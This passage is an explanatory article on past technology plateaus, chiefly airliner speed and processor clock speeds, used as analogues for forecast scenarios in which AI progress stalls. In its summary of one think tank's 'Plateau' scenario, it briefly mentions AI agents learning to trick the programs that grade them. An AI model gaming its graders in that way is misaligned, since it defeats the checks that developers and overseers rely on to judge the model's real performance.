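# Past technology plateaus as templates for a stall in AI progress

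## What a technology plateau is and how AI scenarios use past ones

A technology plateau, or stall, is a period of years in which a measure that had been rising steadily stops or nearly stops rising. Airliner speed, for example, climbed for three decades and has hardly moved since about 1960. Plateaus matter to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because AI has improved fast for more than a decade and nobody knows how long that will continue. When forecasters describe a future in which AI stops improving, they often point to an older technology that plateaued.

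*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four courses that AI might take by 2030 and gives each a "historical analogue". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published it as a working paper in February 2026. The paper gives its authors' views, which are not official OECD policy.

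| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | About the abilities of 2025, in more convenient form | Airliner speed, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Antibiotic discovery, which had a "golden era" from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed |
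| Progress Continues | Systems that do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years over five decades |
| Progress Accelerates | Systems that equal or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues give airliner speed two sentences and each of the other analogues one, and they don't argue that AI resembles any of these technologies. The methods they list are a literature review, expert interviews, standard strategic foresight exercises and trend extrapolation, with no study of historical cases. Their reasons for taking a stall seriously concern AI itself. Larger models may bring weaker gains, training in reasoning may fail to carry over from mathematics and code to other work, and developers may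 run short of computing power, data or money. The only history in this argument is a line about the past "winters" of AI development. The airliner example therefore illustrates a stall but is not evidence that one is coming. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios, and they give two reasons to doubt a complete stall. Based on the past rate, some useful new algorithms will probably appear before 2030, and larger models would still bring some gains even if the returns were disappointing.

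The four analogues also measure different things, so the table doesn't rank them on a single scale from slow to fast. Airliner speed is a level, measured in knots. Antibiotic discovery is a rate, the number of new drugs found in a given period, so it can fall while the stock of useful drugs keeps growing. Moore's law tracks the power of chips, and the sequencing record tracks cost.

The scenarios reached a wider audience the same month, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) included condensed versions of all four, with their analogues, in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The *Report* is a review of the evidence on advanced AI that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes in the foreword that the writers drew on the OECD's research to offer more specific scenarios and help policymakers see the range of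 possible outcomes. The two teams worked closely together. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues thank the *Report*'s writers for their input, and Bengio was one of the nine experts they interviewed. The airliner's appearance in both documents therefore counts as one choice, not two independent ones. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the airliner plateau to physical limits such as the sound barrier, while Bengio and colleagues write only of "practical limitations", which could include cost.

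### Kinds of plateau

In a performance stall, a technology's best performance stops improving, as processor clock speeds did in the mid-2000s. In an adoption stall, the technology works but its use stops spreading, as happened to nuclear power in much of the West after the 1970s.

Performance can stall while adoption continues, as in the Progress Stalls scenario, where companies keep adopting existing models and building products on them. Adoption can also lag behind performance. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors, whereas coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release. Someone who looked only at hospitals could mistake slow adoption for a halt in technical progress.

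Many plateaus are the top of an S-curve, or sigmoid: growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The share of households with a refrigerator followed such a curve in most rich countries. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the moment at which y reaches half of it, and k is the growth rate at the very start. The growth rate at any later moment is k(1 − y/L). At a tenth of the ceiling, then, growth still runs at nine tenths of its first rate, and it falls to half only when y is halfway up. This is why early data say so little about where the ceiling lies. On a noisy chart an S-curve and a true exponential look the same until the S-curve is well on its way to the top.

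A change of measure occurs when progress stops on one measure and effort moves to another that serves the same purpose. When clock speeds stopped rising, for example, chip makers put several processor cores on each chip. A restart is the return of sustained improvement or adoption after a plateau, by the old method or a new one. Neural networks had long been out of favour before their restart around 2012, when researchers began to train them with far more data and computing power.

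### How AI improves, and how a stall would show

Current AI models improve because developers train larger models with more computing power and data (together, "scaling"), find better algorithms, and train models to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Training models to reason became a main source of gains only in 2024.

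One common measure of the result is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the figures that Hobbs and colleagues used, the best 50% horizon for software tasks was 137 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

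The kind of task matters even more. In the same figures, the 50% horizon is above twelve hours for science questions and below two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, so a claim that "AI has stalled" means little unless it specifies the measure.

AI progress on software tasks had not stalled when the OECD paper came out. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), cites METR's estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The 2026 figure is already well above the level at which AI would have stopped improving in the OECD's stall scenario.

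The time horizon also makes it easy to tell a slowdown from a plateau. In Progress Slows, Hobbs and colleagues let each doubling of the horizon take 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the rate they report for software, the next four take about nine, twelve, fifteen and twenty months. The horizon then doubles fewer than five times between late 2025 and mid-2030, compared with about eight times if every doubling took seven months. People living through this might well complain of stagnation, but it would not be a plateau, because the horizon would still grow about twentyfold.

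### What a past case can supply

A past plateau becomes a template when a forecaster uses it to fill in the parts of a scenario that nobody can observe yet. A stall scenario has four such parts: what causes the stall, how long it lasts, what keeps improving in the meantime, and how it ends.

Measured against that list, the airliner is of limited use to the OECD scenario because it illustrates only one cause, a physical limit. Hobbs and colleagues allow for several others, including a sharp fall in investment, public caution, and government policy that halts development on purpose or by accident. The sound barrier is a poor model for any of these because, unlike air resistance, they depend on decisions that people can reverse.

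The scenario covers fewer than five years, because it stops at 2030, while the airliner plateau has lasted more than sixty. A reader who takes the analogy literally will imagine AI standing still for decades, which the paper does not propose. According to the paper, AI could also advance quickly until 2027 and only then level off, and some of the experts who expected slow progress to 2030 still expected AI to reach human level in later decades.

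In the scenario, some things keep improving during the plateau. Existing models become easier to use and spread into more applications. In one variant, AI gets better at narrow problems such as coding and theorem proving without becoming more capable in general. In another, developers teach models to keep track of their own work so that they can reliably carry out simple computer errands. The airliner analogue doesn't include any continued improvements, although aviation did advance after 1960. Neither the scenario nor the analogue includes an end to the plateau.

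### Stalled futures without a precedent

Other institutions have included slow or stalled progress in their scenarios, mostly without a historical model. GO-Science's "Slow Burn" is one of five scenarios it published in June 2026 for use across the British government. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power runs short, current model designs reach their limits, and good data for many specialised kinds of work are scarce. A market correction in 2028 also pushes developers to turn existing models into products. This is a slowdown rather than a plateau, because even the lowest score on GO-Science's capability scale represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In a second scenario, "Open Frontier", progress is just as slow, but the cause is a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips.

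"Slow Burn" names no earlier technology whose progress slowed in this way. Its one historical comparison is about adoption. If organisations fail to absorb AI, its economic legacy could be as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s. In the scenario, developers keep looking for new model designs through the 2030s. A breakthrough could then end the slowdown and find institutions unprepared because they had got used to slow progress.

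The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, goes further in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios whose content it finalized in April 2025. In its "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of high-quality text to train on, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose patience. By late 2026 general progress has flattened, though engineers keep compressing the best models into small, cheap ones that run on a phone. The leading company then stakes its future on a training run five times larger than any before it, and the scenario gives two possible endings. If the run disappoints, AI shares collapse and a mild "AI winter" follows until investors cautiously return during 2028. If it succeeds, progress restarts within months.

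CFG thus fills in all four parts, but its only precedents are passing references to AI winters and the dot-com bust. The omission looks deliberate, because CFG's account of its methods argues that AI's speed, its growing part in its own research and the uncertainty of geopolitics "limit the utility of historical analogies". That is a serious objection, especially to borrowing a plateau's length or ending from a technology that could not help to improve itself. But without historical cases, the scenario gives no reason why its plateau should last a year or two rather than twenty, and readers have no outside case to check it against.

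Past cases can provide that check if they are detailed enough. Asking the same five questions about every case brings out the details that a scenario needs.

1. What stopped? The answer has to name a measure, and to say whether performance or adoption stalled. "Aviation" did not stop in 1960; the speed of airliners did.
2. What stopped it? A law of physics, rising costs, a lack of easy discoveries and a loss of public consent can all produce the same flat line on a chart, but they do not yield to the same remedies.
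3. What kept improving? This is where a change of measure shows up, and with it the possibility that users hardly noticed the plateau.
4. How long did it last? A plateau that has ended has a length. One that is still going on has only a minimum length, so an average over finished plateaus will come out too short.
5. What restarted it, if anything did? More money for the old method and the arrival of a new one are very different endings. A forecaster can watch budgets for signs of the first, but the second may give no warning.

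## Passenger aircraft speed

Airliner speed, which Hobbs and colleagues chose as the model for their stalled-AI scenario, rose about fivefold in three decades and then stopped rising. The Ford Tri-Motor, a three-engined airliner of the late 1920s, cruised at 172 km/h (93 knots), according to NASA's *Velocity Data Sheet*. Propeller airliners reached about 300 knots in the 1940s. The first jets cruised at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most jets in service in the late 1990s averaged about 500. The later figures, from the 1940s on, come from *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, the 1999 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report that Hobbs and colleagues cite for the plateau.

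MIT School of Engineering's 2009 explainer *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives speeds of 525 knots for the Boeing 707, the standard long-range jet of the 1960s, and 480 to 510 knots for the airliners of 2009. These figures show jets becoming slightly slower since the 1960s, while the climate panel's show them becoming slightly faster, probably because one source uses manufacturers' specified speeds and the other uses averages. Both sources show a plateau, with speeds changing by not much more than a tenth since about 1960.

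The speed record for all aircraft is a separate series from passenger aircraft speed, though people often confuse the two. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached Mach 6.7 (6.7 times the speed of sound) in 1967. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current record for jets in 1976. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes such machines as "special-purpose speedsters" that the rest of aviation was never going to follow. Governments paid for them for research and reconnaissance, and the record stopped rising because governments no longer needed faster aircraft, not because of ticket prices or noise rules. By 1976, ordinary airliners had already gone more than fifteen years without getting faster.

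### Why flying faster costs more

Airliners cruise at 480 to 510 knots, which is 83 to 89% of the speed of sound in the cold air at that altitude (about 575 knots). Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, and at Mach 0.85 some of it moves faster than sound. That air then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which turns energy of motion into heat and can make the flow break away from the wing. The resulting resistance, called wave drag, is almost absent up to a speed that depends on the wing's shape, then climbs steeply.

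Designers can delay the climb in drag by sweeping the wings back, but aeronautics professor Mark Drela points out in an answer for MIT School of Engineering that a slower aircraft needs less sweep and can therefore be smaller, lighter and cheaper. The 707's wings were swept back 35 degrees, while those of the Boeing 777, a long-range jet of the 1990s, are swept 31.6 degrees.

Well past the speed of sound, wave drag falls again. For a thin wing, Starr, in *The Supersonic Conundrum*, gives the wave-drag coefficient, a measure of drag that allows for the size of the wing and the density and speed of the air, as

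4α² / √(M² − 1),

where M is the Mach number and α is the angle, in radians, at which the wing meets the air. A faster aircraft can hold itself up at a smaller angle, so the top of the fraction shrinks while the bottom grows. Starr's angles for Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, are about 7 degrees at Mach 1.4 and 3.5 degrees at Mach 2. With these the coefficient drops from 0.061 to 0.0086. (The formula breaks down close to Mach 1, where it would make the drag infinite.) The "sound barrier" is therefore a hump. An airliner can cruise below it or well beyond it, but cruising on top of it makes little sense. That ruled out the kind of progress that had taken airliners from 100 to 500 knots, a bit more speed with each new model. The next step had to be a leap to about twice the speed.

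An aircraft beyond the hump still has high drag for its weight, as its lift-to-drag ratio shows. In level cruise, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so an aircraft with a ratio of 17 needs thrust equal to a seventeenth of its weight, and one with a ratio of 7 needs a seventh. Supersonic aircraft have low ratios because of wave drag. As the aviation engineer Tony Farina explains in Live Science's *How did the Concorde fly so fast?*, a wing that works well at supersonic speeds also usually provides poor lift at take-off and landing.

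Engines pull in the same direction. A jet engine produces thrust by taking in air and throwing it out backwards faster than it came in:

thrust = (mass of air per second) × (exhaust speed − flight speed).

The energy left behind in the exhaust grows with the square of the difference between the exhaust's speed and the aircraft's. An engine that moves twice as much air and speeds it up half as much gives the same thrust and wastes half as much energy. High-bypass engines, which entered airline service around 1970, do this with a large front fan that sends most of the air around the engine's core (up to 93% in the newest designs of 2009). But their thrust falls quickly as the aircraft's speed approaches that of the exhaust, and a fan nearly ten feet across creates a lot of drag. Drela says such engines are most efficient at somewhat lower speeds, so aircraft makers favour somewhat slower aircraft.

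### What doubling the speed cost in fuel

The Breguet range equation combines all of this. It gives the distance R that an aircraft can cruise:

R = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀ / W₁).

V is the speed, c is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour per unit of thrust, L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, and W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. The difference between the two weights is the weight of the fuel burned.

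The table applies the equation to Concorde and the Boeing 747-400, a large subsonic jet, over 6,580 km, Concorde's range. The speeds, weights, range and 747 seat count are from Bolt Flight's *Boeing 747-400 vs. Concorde*. Concorde's seat count of 100 is from *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, an essay by Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner. The lift-to-drag ratios and fuel rates are round engineering values.

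| | Concorde | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed, V | 2,179 km/h | 939 km/h |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7 | 17 |
| Fuel rate, c (per hour) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (V / c) × (L/D) | 12,700 km | 26,600 km |
| Maximum take-off weight | 185 tonnes | 397 tonnes |
| Share of that weight burned over 6,580 km | 40% | 22% |
| Seats | 100 | 416 |
| Fuel per seat | about 750 kg | about 210 kg |

Concorde flew 2.3 times as fast as a 747 and burned about 3.6 times as much fuel per seat. The fuel ratio is an underestimate, because a 747 going only 6,580 km would take off far below its maximum weight and burn less than the table shows. The equation also leaves out take-off and climb, when Concorde used afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust.

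Concorde's high fuel use came from its poor lift-to-drag ratio and its weight per seat, not from speed as such. The poor lift-to-drag ratio doubled the fuel needed to carry each tonne a given distance, and Concorde needed 1.85 tonnes of take-off weight for every seat, against 0.95 for the 747. Its engines also burned twice as much fuel per unit of thrust, but it covered 2.3 times the distance in each hour, so those two effects nearly cancelled.

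Flying Concorde more slowly would not have saved much fuel. A contributor to *Posts about "Fuel Burn"*, an archive of a pilots' forum, writes that the aircraft flew about as far on a given amount of fuel at Mach 0.93 as at Mach 2. If that is right, the supersonic design raised the airlines' fuel costs at any speed. Concorde also had very little range to spare. London to New York was at the limit of its range, according to Starr in *Concorde An Engineering Failure*, and flights from Washington had to limit the number of passengers.

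### The supersonic airliners

Early in the jet age, few people in the industry expected speeds to plateau. *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, by the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg, predicted that supersonic aircraft would probably carry most long-haul traffic. Fighters and bombers had already broken the sound barrier, and airliners had followed military aircraft from propellers to jets. Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde in 1962, and the United States and the Soviet Union started their own programmes in 1963. The American design, the Boeing 2707, was meant to carry 300 passengers at almost three times the speed of sound.

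Noise was a problem from the start, because a supersonic aircraft trails shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom all along its route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had military jets make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to find out whether the public would tolerate them. The test did much to turn opinion against supersonic flight over the US, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). More than a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could never learn to live with the booms.

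Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1971. The National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) attributes the decision to doubts about the economics and environmental effects, and to technology that was not ready. In 1973 the FAA banned civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States, and many other countries adopted similar bans.

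The oil price rise of 1973 then hit Concorde hardest because it burned the most fuel of any airliner. Airlines had once held options on more than a hundred Concordes, but almost all of them withdrew, and only 14 aircraft entered regular service, with the state airlines of Britain and France. The Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers only briefly. Concorde began passenger flights in 1976 and lost money on nearly every route except London to New York. British Airways later made an operating profit by cutting routes and raising fares, but only because the government had absorbed the cost of development. According to Boom Supersonic, a ticket eventually cost $20,000 in 2016 dollars. A fatal crash in 2000, the fall in air travel after September 2001 and rising maintenance costs ended the service in 2003.

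By then NASA had already tried again to develop a supersonic airliner. Its High-Speed Research programme of the 1990s aimed at a 300-seat aircraft that would fly at Mach 2.4, with fares only 20% above those of ordinary jets. The National Research Council reported an optimistic forecast that there would be enough passengers to fill 600 to 1,500 such aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* cites a Boeing study which found that a supersonic airliner could succeed only if it matched the best ordinary jets on noise and running costs. No design could do that. NASA closed the programme in 1998 for lack of an industrial partner, and nobody built any of the forecast aircraft.

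### Three explanations for the plateau

Hobbs and colleagues argue that the sound barrier and the rapid rise in drag made faster aircraft "impractical for passenger travel". This physical explanation accounts well for why speeds levelled off within a few years, close to the point where drag starts to climb, and why rival manufacturers have stayed in the same narrow band ever since. But Concorde routinely carried passengers past the sound barrier, so "impractical" has to cover economics as well as physics. Physics made faster flight more expensive, and whether anyone would pay for it depended on fuel costs, fares and how much passengers valued their time.

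Drela's answer is that "the main issue is fuel economy." If he is right, airliners should have slowed a little as engines improved, which is what the MIT figures show. An aircraft that offered slightly more speed for slightly more fuel should also have sold badly. A contributor to the FlyerTalk forum thread *Airplane speed* notes that the Convair 990, an early jet that cruised at about 535 knots, did sell badly, but adds that it "never worked out properly". Speed may therefore not have been the reason.

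Better evidence comes from what passengers would pay. The National Research Council published an estimate that a supersonic airliner charging 10% more than ordinary jets would capture about 300 billion seat-miles a year, falling to about 200 billion at premiums above 20%. Passengers on discount fares, who made up about 40% of the market, would pay a premium of no more than 5 to 10%. That is very little for the six or seven hours a supersonic aircraft would save on long Pacific routes. An aircraft that burns several times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary jet has little chance of keeping its fares that low.

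Fuel economy explains the length of the plateau much better than its beginning. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, a decade before high-bypass engines arrived and more than a decade before the oil price rise. During those years, manufacturers and governments still expected faster airliners to prevail and spent heavily on developing them.

Boom Supersonic puts much of the blame on governments. It says they built large supersonic aircraft for national glory before the technology was ready, then banned supersonic flight over land. The company has a commercial interest in repealing that ban, but part of its argument is strong. Small business jets would have been a sensible place to start, because they are easier to make quiet and their buyers will pay for speed. But business jets fly 75% of their miles over land, so the ban removed most of the benefit. The National Research Council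 agreed that permission to fly supersonically over land would have greatly improved the economics. Smithsonian magazine says a supersonic airliner was within the state of the art and became an "economic non-starter" only because of the bans.

The timing is evidence against the ban as the main cause. Airliner speed had been flat for more than ten years when the rule came in, and Congress had dropped the 2707 two years before the rule. Manufacturers could see a ban coming by the late 1960s, which makes this evidence weaker but doesn't eliminate it. Transatlantic flights are a better test because the rule left supersonic flight over the ocean legal, and Concorde still lost money on most of its routes there. No rule stopped airlines from flying at Mach 0.95 either. Boom also claims in its own essay that growth in travel has created a market for more than 1,000 small supersonic airliners "even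 without supersonic flight over land", and that better materials, aerodynamics and engines can now make them profitable at business-class fares. If that is true, old technology and a smaller market limited airliner speed more than the law did.

The company also suspects that the ban was protectionism aimed at Concorde. It argues that if noise had been the real concern, the government would have limited noise rather than speed. The FAA says in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that it had no basis for setting a noise limit in 1973, because it could not reliably monitor or control booms and researchers had found no level of boom that the public would accept.

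Each explanation seems to account for a different part of the plateau. Because of drag, the next increase in speed had to be a large one. The attempt failed because of fuel and fares, and the ban then ruled out the cheapest way to try again.

The three explanations imply different kinds of stall for AI. If a barrier like drag were the cause, all the leading developers would get stuck at about the same performance, however much each spent. Further scaling would bring smaller and smaller gains, and progress would require a new kind of system that might at first be worse value than the old one. If economics were the cause, developers would know how to build better models but find too few customers willing to pay for them, so the best scores would level off while the price of any given performance kept falling. The market correction in the Government Office for Science's "Slow Burn" scenario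 has a similar effect. Such a stall could end when computing became cheaper, without a scientific breakthrough. If regulation were the cause, progress would stop where the rules applied but continue elsewhere, for example in military programmes or in other countries. The airliner case suggests that lifting a ban does not produce a quick restart, because after fifty years there may be no product ready.

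### What kept improving

Airlines and manufacturers kept making progress after speed levelled off, but they began to measure it by the cost of moving each passenger rather than by speed. The 747 shows why this suited them. With 416 seats at 939 km/h, it produces about 390,000 seat-kilometres per hour of flight, nearly twice the 218,000 or so that Concorde produced with 100 seats at 2,179 km/h. The 747 also used far less fuel per seat.

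The new engines cut fuel use, and cheaper seats brought in passengers who had never flown before. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Inflation-adjusted fares fell substantially, and the risk of dying on a flight fell by more than 95% between the 1970s and the early 2020s. In 1992 the National Research Council projected that traffic would double from two trillion passenger-miles in 2000 to four trillion in 2020, with most passengers still flying on subsonic aircraft.

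Aviation became a means of mass transport during decades when cruise speed barely rose, so someone who tracked only speed would have called it stagnant. But a flight from London to New York takes no less time now than it did in the 1960s, and fuel savings don't compensate travellers who want a shorter trip.

### The attempted restart

Engineers now have two ways of dealing with the boom. One is to stop it from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the surface. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this technique, called Mach cutoff, on 10 February 2025 with the XB-1, a small test aircraft that had first broken the sound barrier two weeks earlier.

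In still air, the technique works only while the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. On a mild day that is about 660 knots, or roughly Mach 1.15 at cruising altitude. An airliner using it over land would fly about a third faster than today's jets, which is useful but well short of Concorde's Mach 2.

The other way is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves don't merge into a loud boom. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft, has a very long nose that should reduce the noise to a quiet thump. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). That flight could not show whether the aircraft is quiet, because the booms of the F-15 flying beside it drowned out any sound it made. A week later the X-59 reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for its main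 tests (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'*, 2026). NASA plans to fly it over several American communities and ask residents what they heard, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City but with an aircraft designed to be far quieter. Regulators in the United States and abroad would then use the answers to set noise standards.

In June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land as long as the boom's pressure at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Planners in the 1960s had hoped that people would accept about 1 pound per square foot, nine times as much, but by 1992 the National Research Council doubted that they would. The proposed limit is so strict that it mainly suits Mach cutoff. The FAA says it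 would not yet permit low-boom flights like those of the X-59 to exceed the limit, because the technology needs more research.

The proposal would not be enough to start a passenger service. A new airliner also needs noise standards for take-off and landing, and the FAA does not expect anyone to apply for approval of a new aircraft type because of this rule alone. *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (Walsh, 2026) reported that a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, was due later in 2026 and that the agency wanted both rules to be final by mid-2027. Public comments on the first were due by 17 August (Knobbe Martens, *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*, 2026). A bill to allow supersonic flight without an audible boom was waiting for the Senate at the end of June (Weitering, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). The International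 Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards for air travel, does not expect to finish its standard for low-boom flight until 2031.

If the ban was the main obstacle, manufacturers should bring supersonic business jets or small airliners to market within a decade or so of its repeal. If fuel and fares were the main obstacle, repeal will change little unless the new designs are much cheaper to run than Concorde. It is too early to tell which it was. No airline has offered supersonic passenger service since 2003, so the plateau has not ended.

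## Processor clock speeds

Processor clock speed is the other common example of a performance stall. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. One megahertz (MHz) is a million steps per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. The first figure in the table comes from *CPU DB*, a 2012 Stanford study of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. The figures for 1982 to 2010 come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2012), the opening chapter of the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson.

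| Year | Processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004, the first single-chip processor | 0.74 MHz |
| 1982 | Intel 80286 | 12.5 MHz |
| 1989 | Intel 80486 | 25 MHz |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 66 MHz |
| 1997 | Intel Pentium Pro | 200 MHz |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium III | 1,000 MHz |
| 2003 | Intel Pentium 4 Xeon | 3,200 MHz |
| 2010 | Intel Nehalem Xeon | 3,330 MHz |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 3,200 MHz, with bursts of 6,200 MHz |

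From 1986 to 2003, the clock speed of the best processors grew by almost 40% a year, doubling about every two years. In the 21 years after 2003, it didn't quite double, even counting the speed that the 2024 chip reaches only in short bursts.

Sources differ on when the plateau began. Danowitz and colleagues date it from 2000. Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, saw a sharp turn in the clock speeds of Intel's chips at the start of 2003. *Median system cpu clock frequency over last 15 years* (2024) puts the end of growth at around 2010. Slower product lines had more room to catch up, which may explain the 2010 date.

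### What the industry expected

Intel's clock speed forecasts were too low for years. In 1989 its engineers expected 150 MHz chips in 1996 and 250 MHz chips in 2000. Chips actually reached 200 MHz in 1996, so Albert Yu, the head of Intel's microprocessor products, raised the forecast for 2000 to 900 MHz in *The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996) and added a forecast of 4 GHz for 2006. The chips of 2000 beat the new forecast too, so by then a bold prediction must have seemed prudent.

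In 2000, AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at &lt; 1 volt* estimated that the Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. At Intel's developer conference in August 2001, an executive demonstrated a laboratory Pentium 4 at 3.5 GHz and said the company expected the design to reach 10 GHz in its lifetime (Grevstad 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). The fastest Pentium 4 that Intel ever sold ran at 3.8 GHz. Yu's earlier figure of 4 GHz was therefore nearly right, although Yu had presented it as one point in a continuing rise and it was close to the peak.

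The most careful forecast was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a plan that more than 800 people wrote so that makers of chips, materials and equipment could work to one timetable. It forecast clock speeds of 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). According to the economist Neil Thompson (2020), a desktop chip would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018 if growth had continued at the rate of 1985 to 2002, whereas a real one had six cores at 4 GHz.

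The roadmap correctly concluded that clock speed could no longer double with each generation of chips, and it identified the causes, including power. Even so, its forecast for 2016 was about seven times too high.

Later editions of the roadmap assumed slower growth in clock speed. Kahng, one of the people in charge, reports in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that the assumed growth was 17% a year in 2001, 8% from 2007 and about 4% in the plans for 2013. By the time the group chose 8%, product speeds were visibly flattening. The group kept some growth in the model because it felt that a forecast of zero would stall research that other kinds of chip needed. The roadmap was therefore partly a target, but outsiders could easily mistake it for a prediction or even for data. The source note for *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in the futurist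 Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists roadmap figures as its "data" for 2001 to 2016.

### Why smaller transistors stopped running cool

A transistor is a switch, and a processor uses power each time one of them flips. This dynamic power follows

P ∝ C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and its wires take up per volt), V is the voltage and f is the frequency of switching. The formula seems to rule out fast clocks on crowded chips, because more transistors and more flips per second both mean more heat. For thirty years manufacturers escaped by making transistors smaller in a particular way, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues set out in 1974.

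Suppose that engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by k, and the voltage as well.

1. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the switch divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
2. The switch has to move a charge of C × V, which falls by k². The current that moves the charge falls by only k. Each flip therefore takes 1/k of the time, and f can rise by k.
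3. The power of one transistor changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².
4. Each square millimetre now holds k² times as many transistors, so the power per square millimetre changes by k² × 1/k² = 1.

This result is called Dennard scaling. Each generation of manufacturing usually shrank transistor dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area and let them run 40% faster without making the chip hotter.

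Dennard scaling depends on the falling voltage, and the voltage could not fall forever. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V_threshold / S).

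S is at least 60 millivolts at room temperature because it depends on the heat energy of the electrons, and making transistors smaller does not lower this limit. The roadmap's targets cut the threshold of fast transistors from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 volts in 2007 and allowed leakage to increase a hundredfold. Manufacturers could not accept that much leakage, and supply voltages settled near 1 volt instead of falling to the roadmap's 2016 target of 0.4 volts.

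The table follows a hypothetical chip through three generations, with k² equal to 2. The chip keeps the same area and starts with 100 million transistors at 1.2 volts and 3 GHz, using 60 watts. The voltage falls as Dennard scaling requires in the first case and stays at 1.2 volts in the other two.

| Generation | Transistors | Dennard scaling: voltage, clock, power | Voltage stuck, clock rises as before | Voltage stuck, clock stays at 3 GHz |
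|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 million | 1.20 V, 3.0 GHz, 60 W | 60 W | 60 W |
| 1 | 200 million | 0.85 V, 4.2 GHz, 60 W | 120 W | 85 W |
| 2 | 400 million | 0.60 V, 6.0 GHz, 60 W | 240 W | 120 W |
| 3 | 800 million | 0.42 V, 8.5 GHz, 60 W | 480 W | 170 W |

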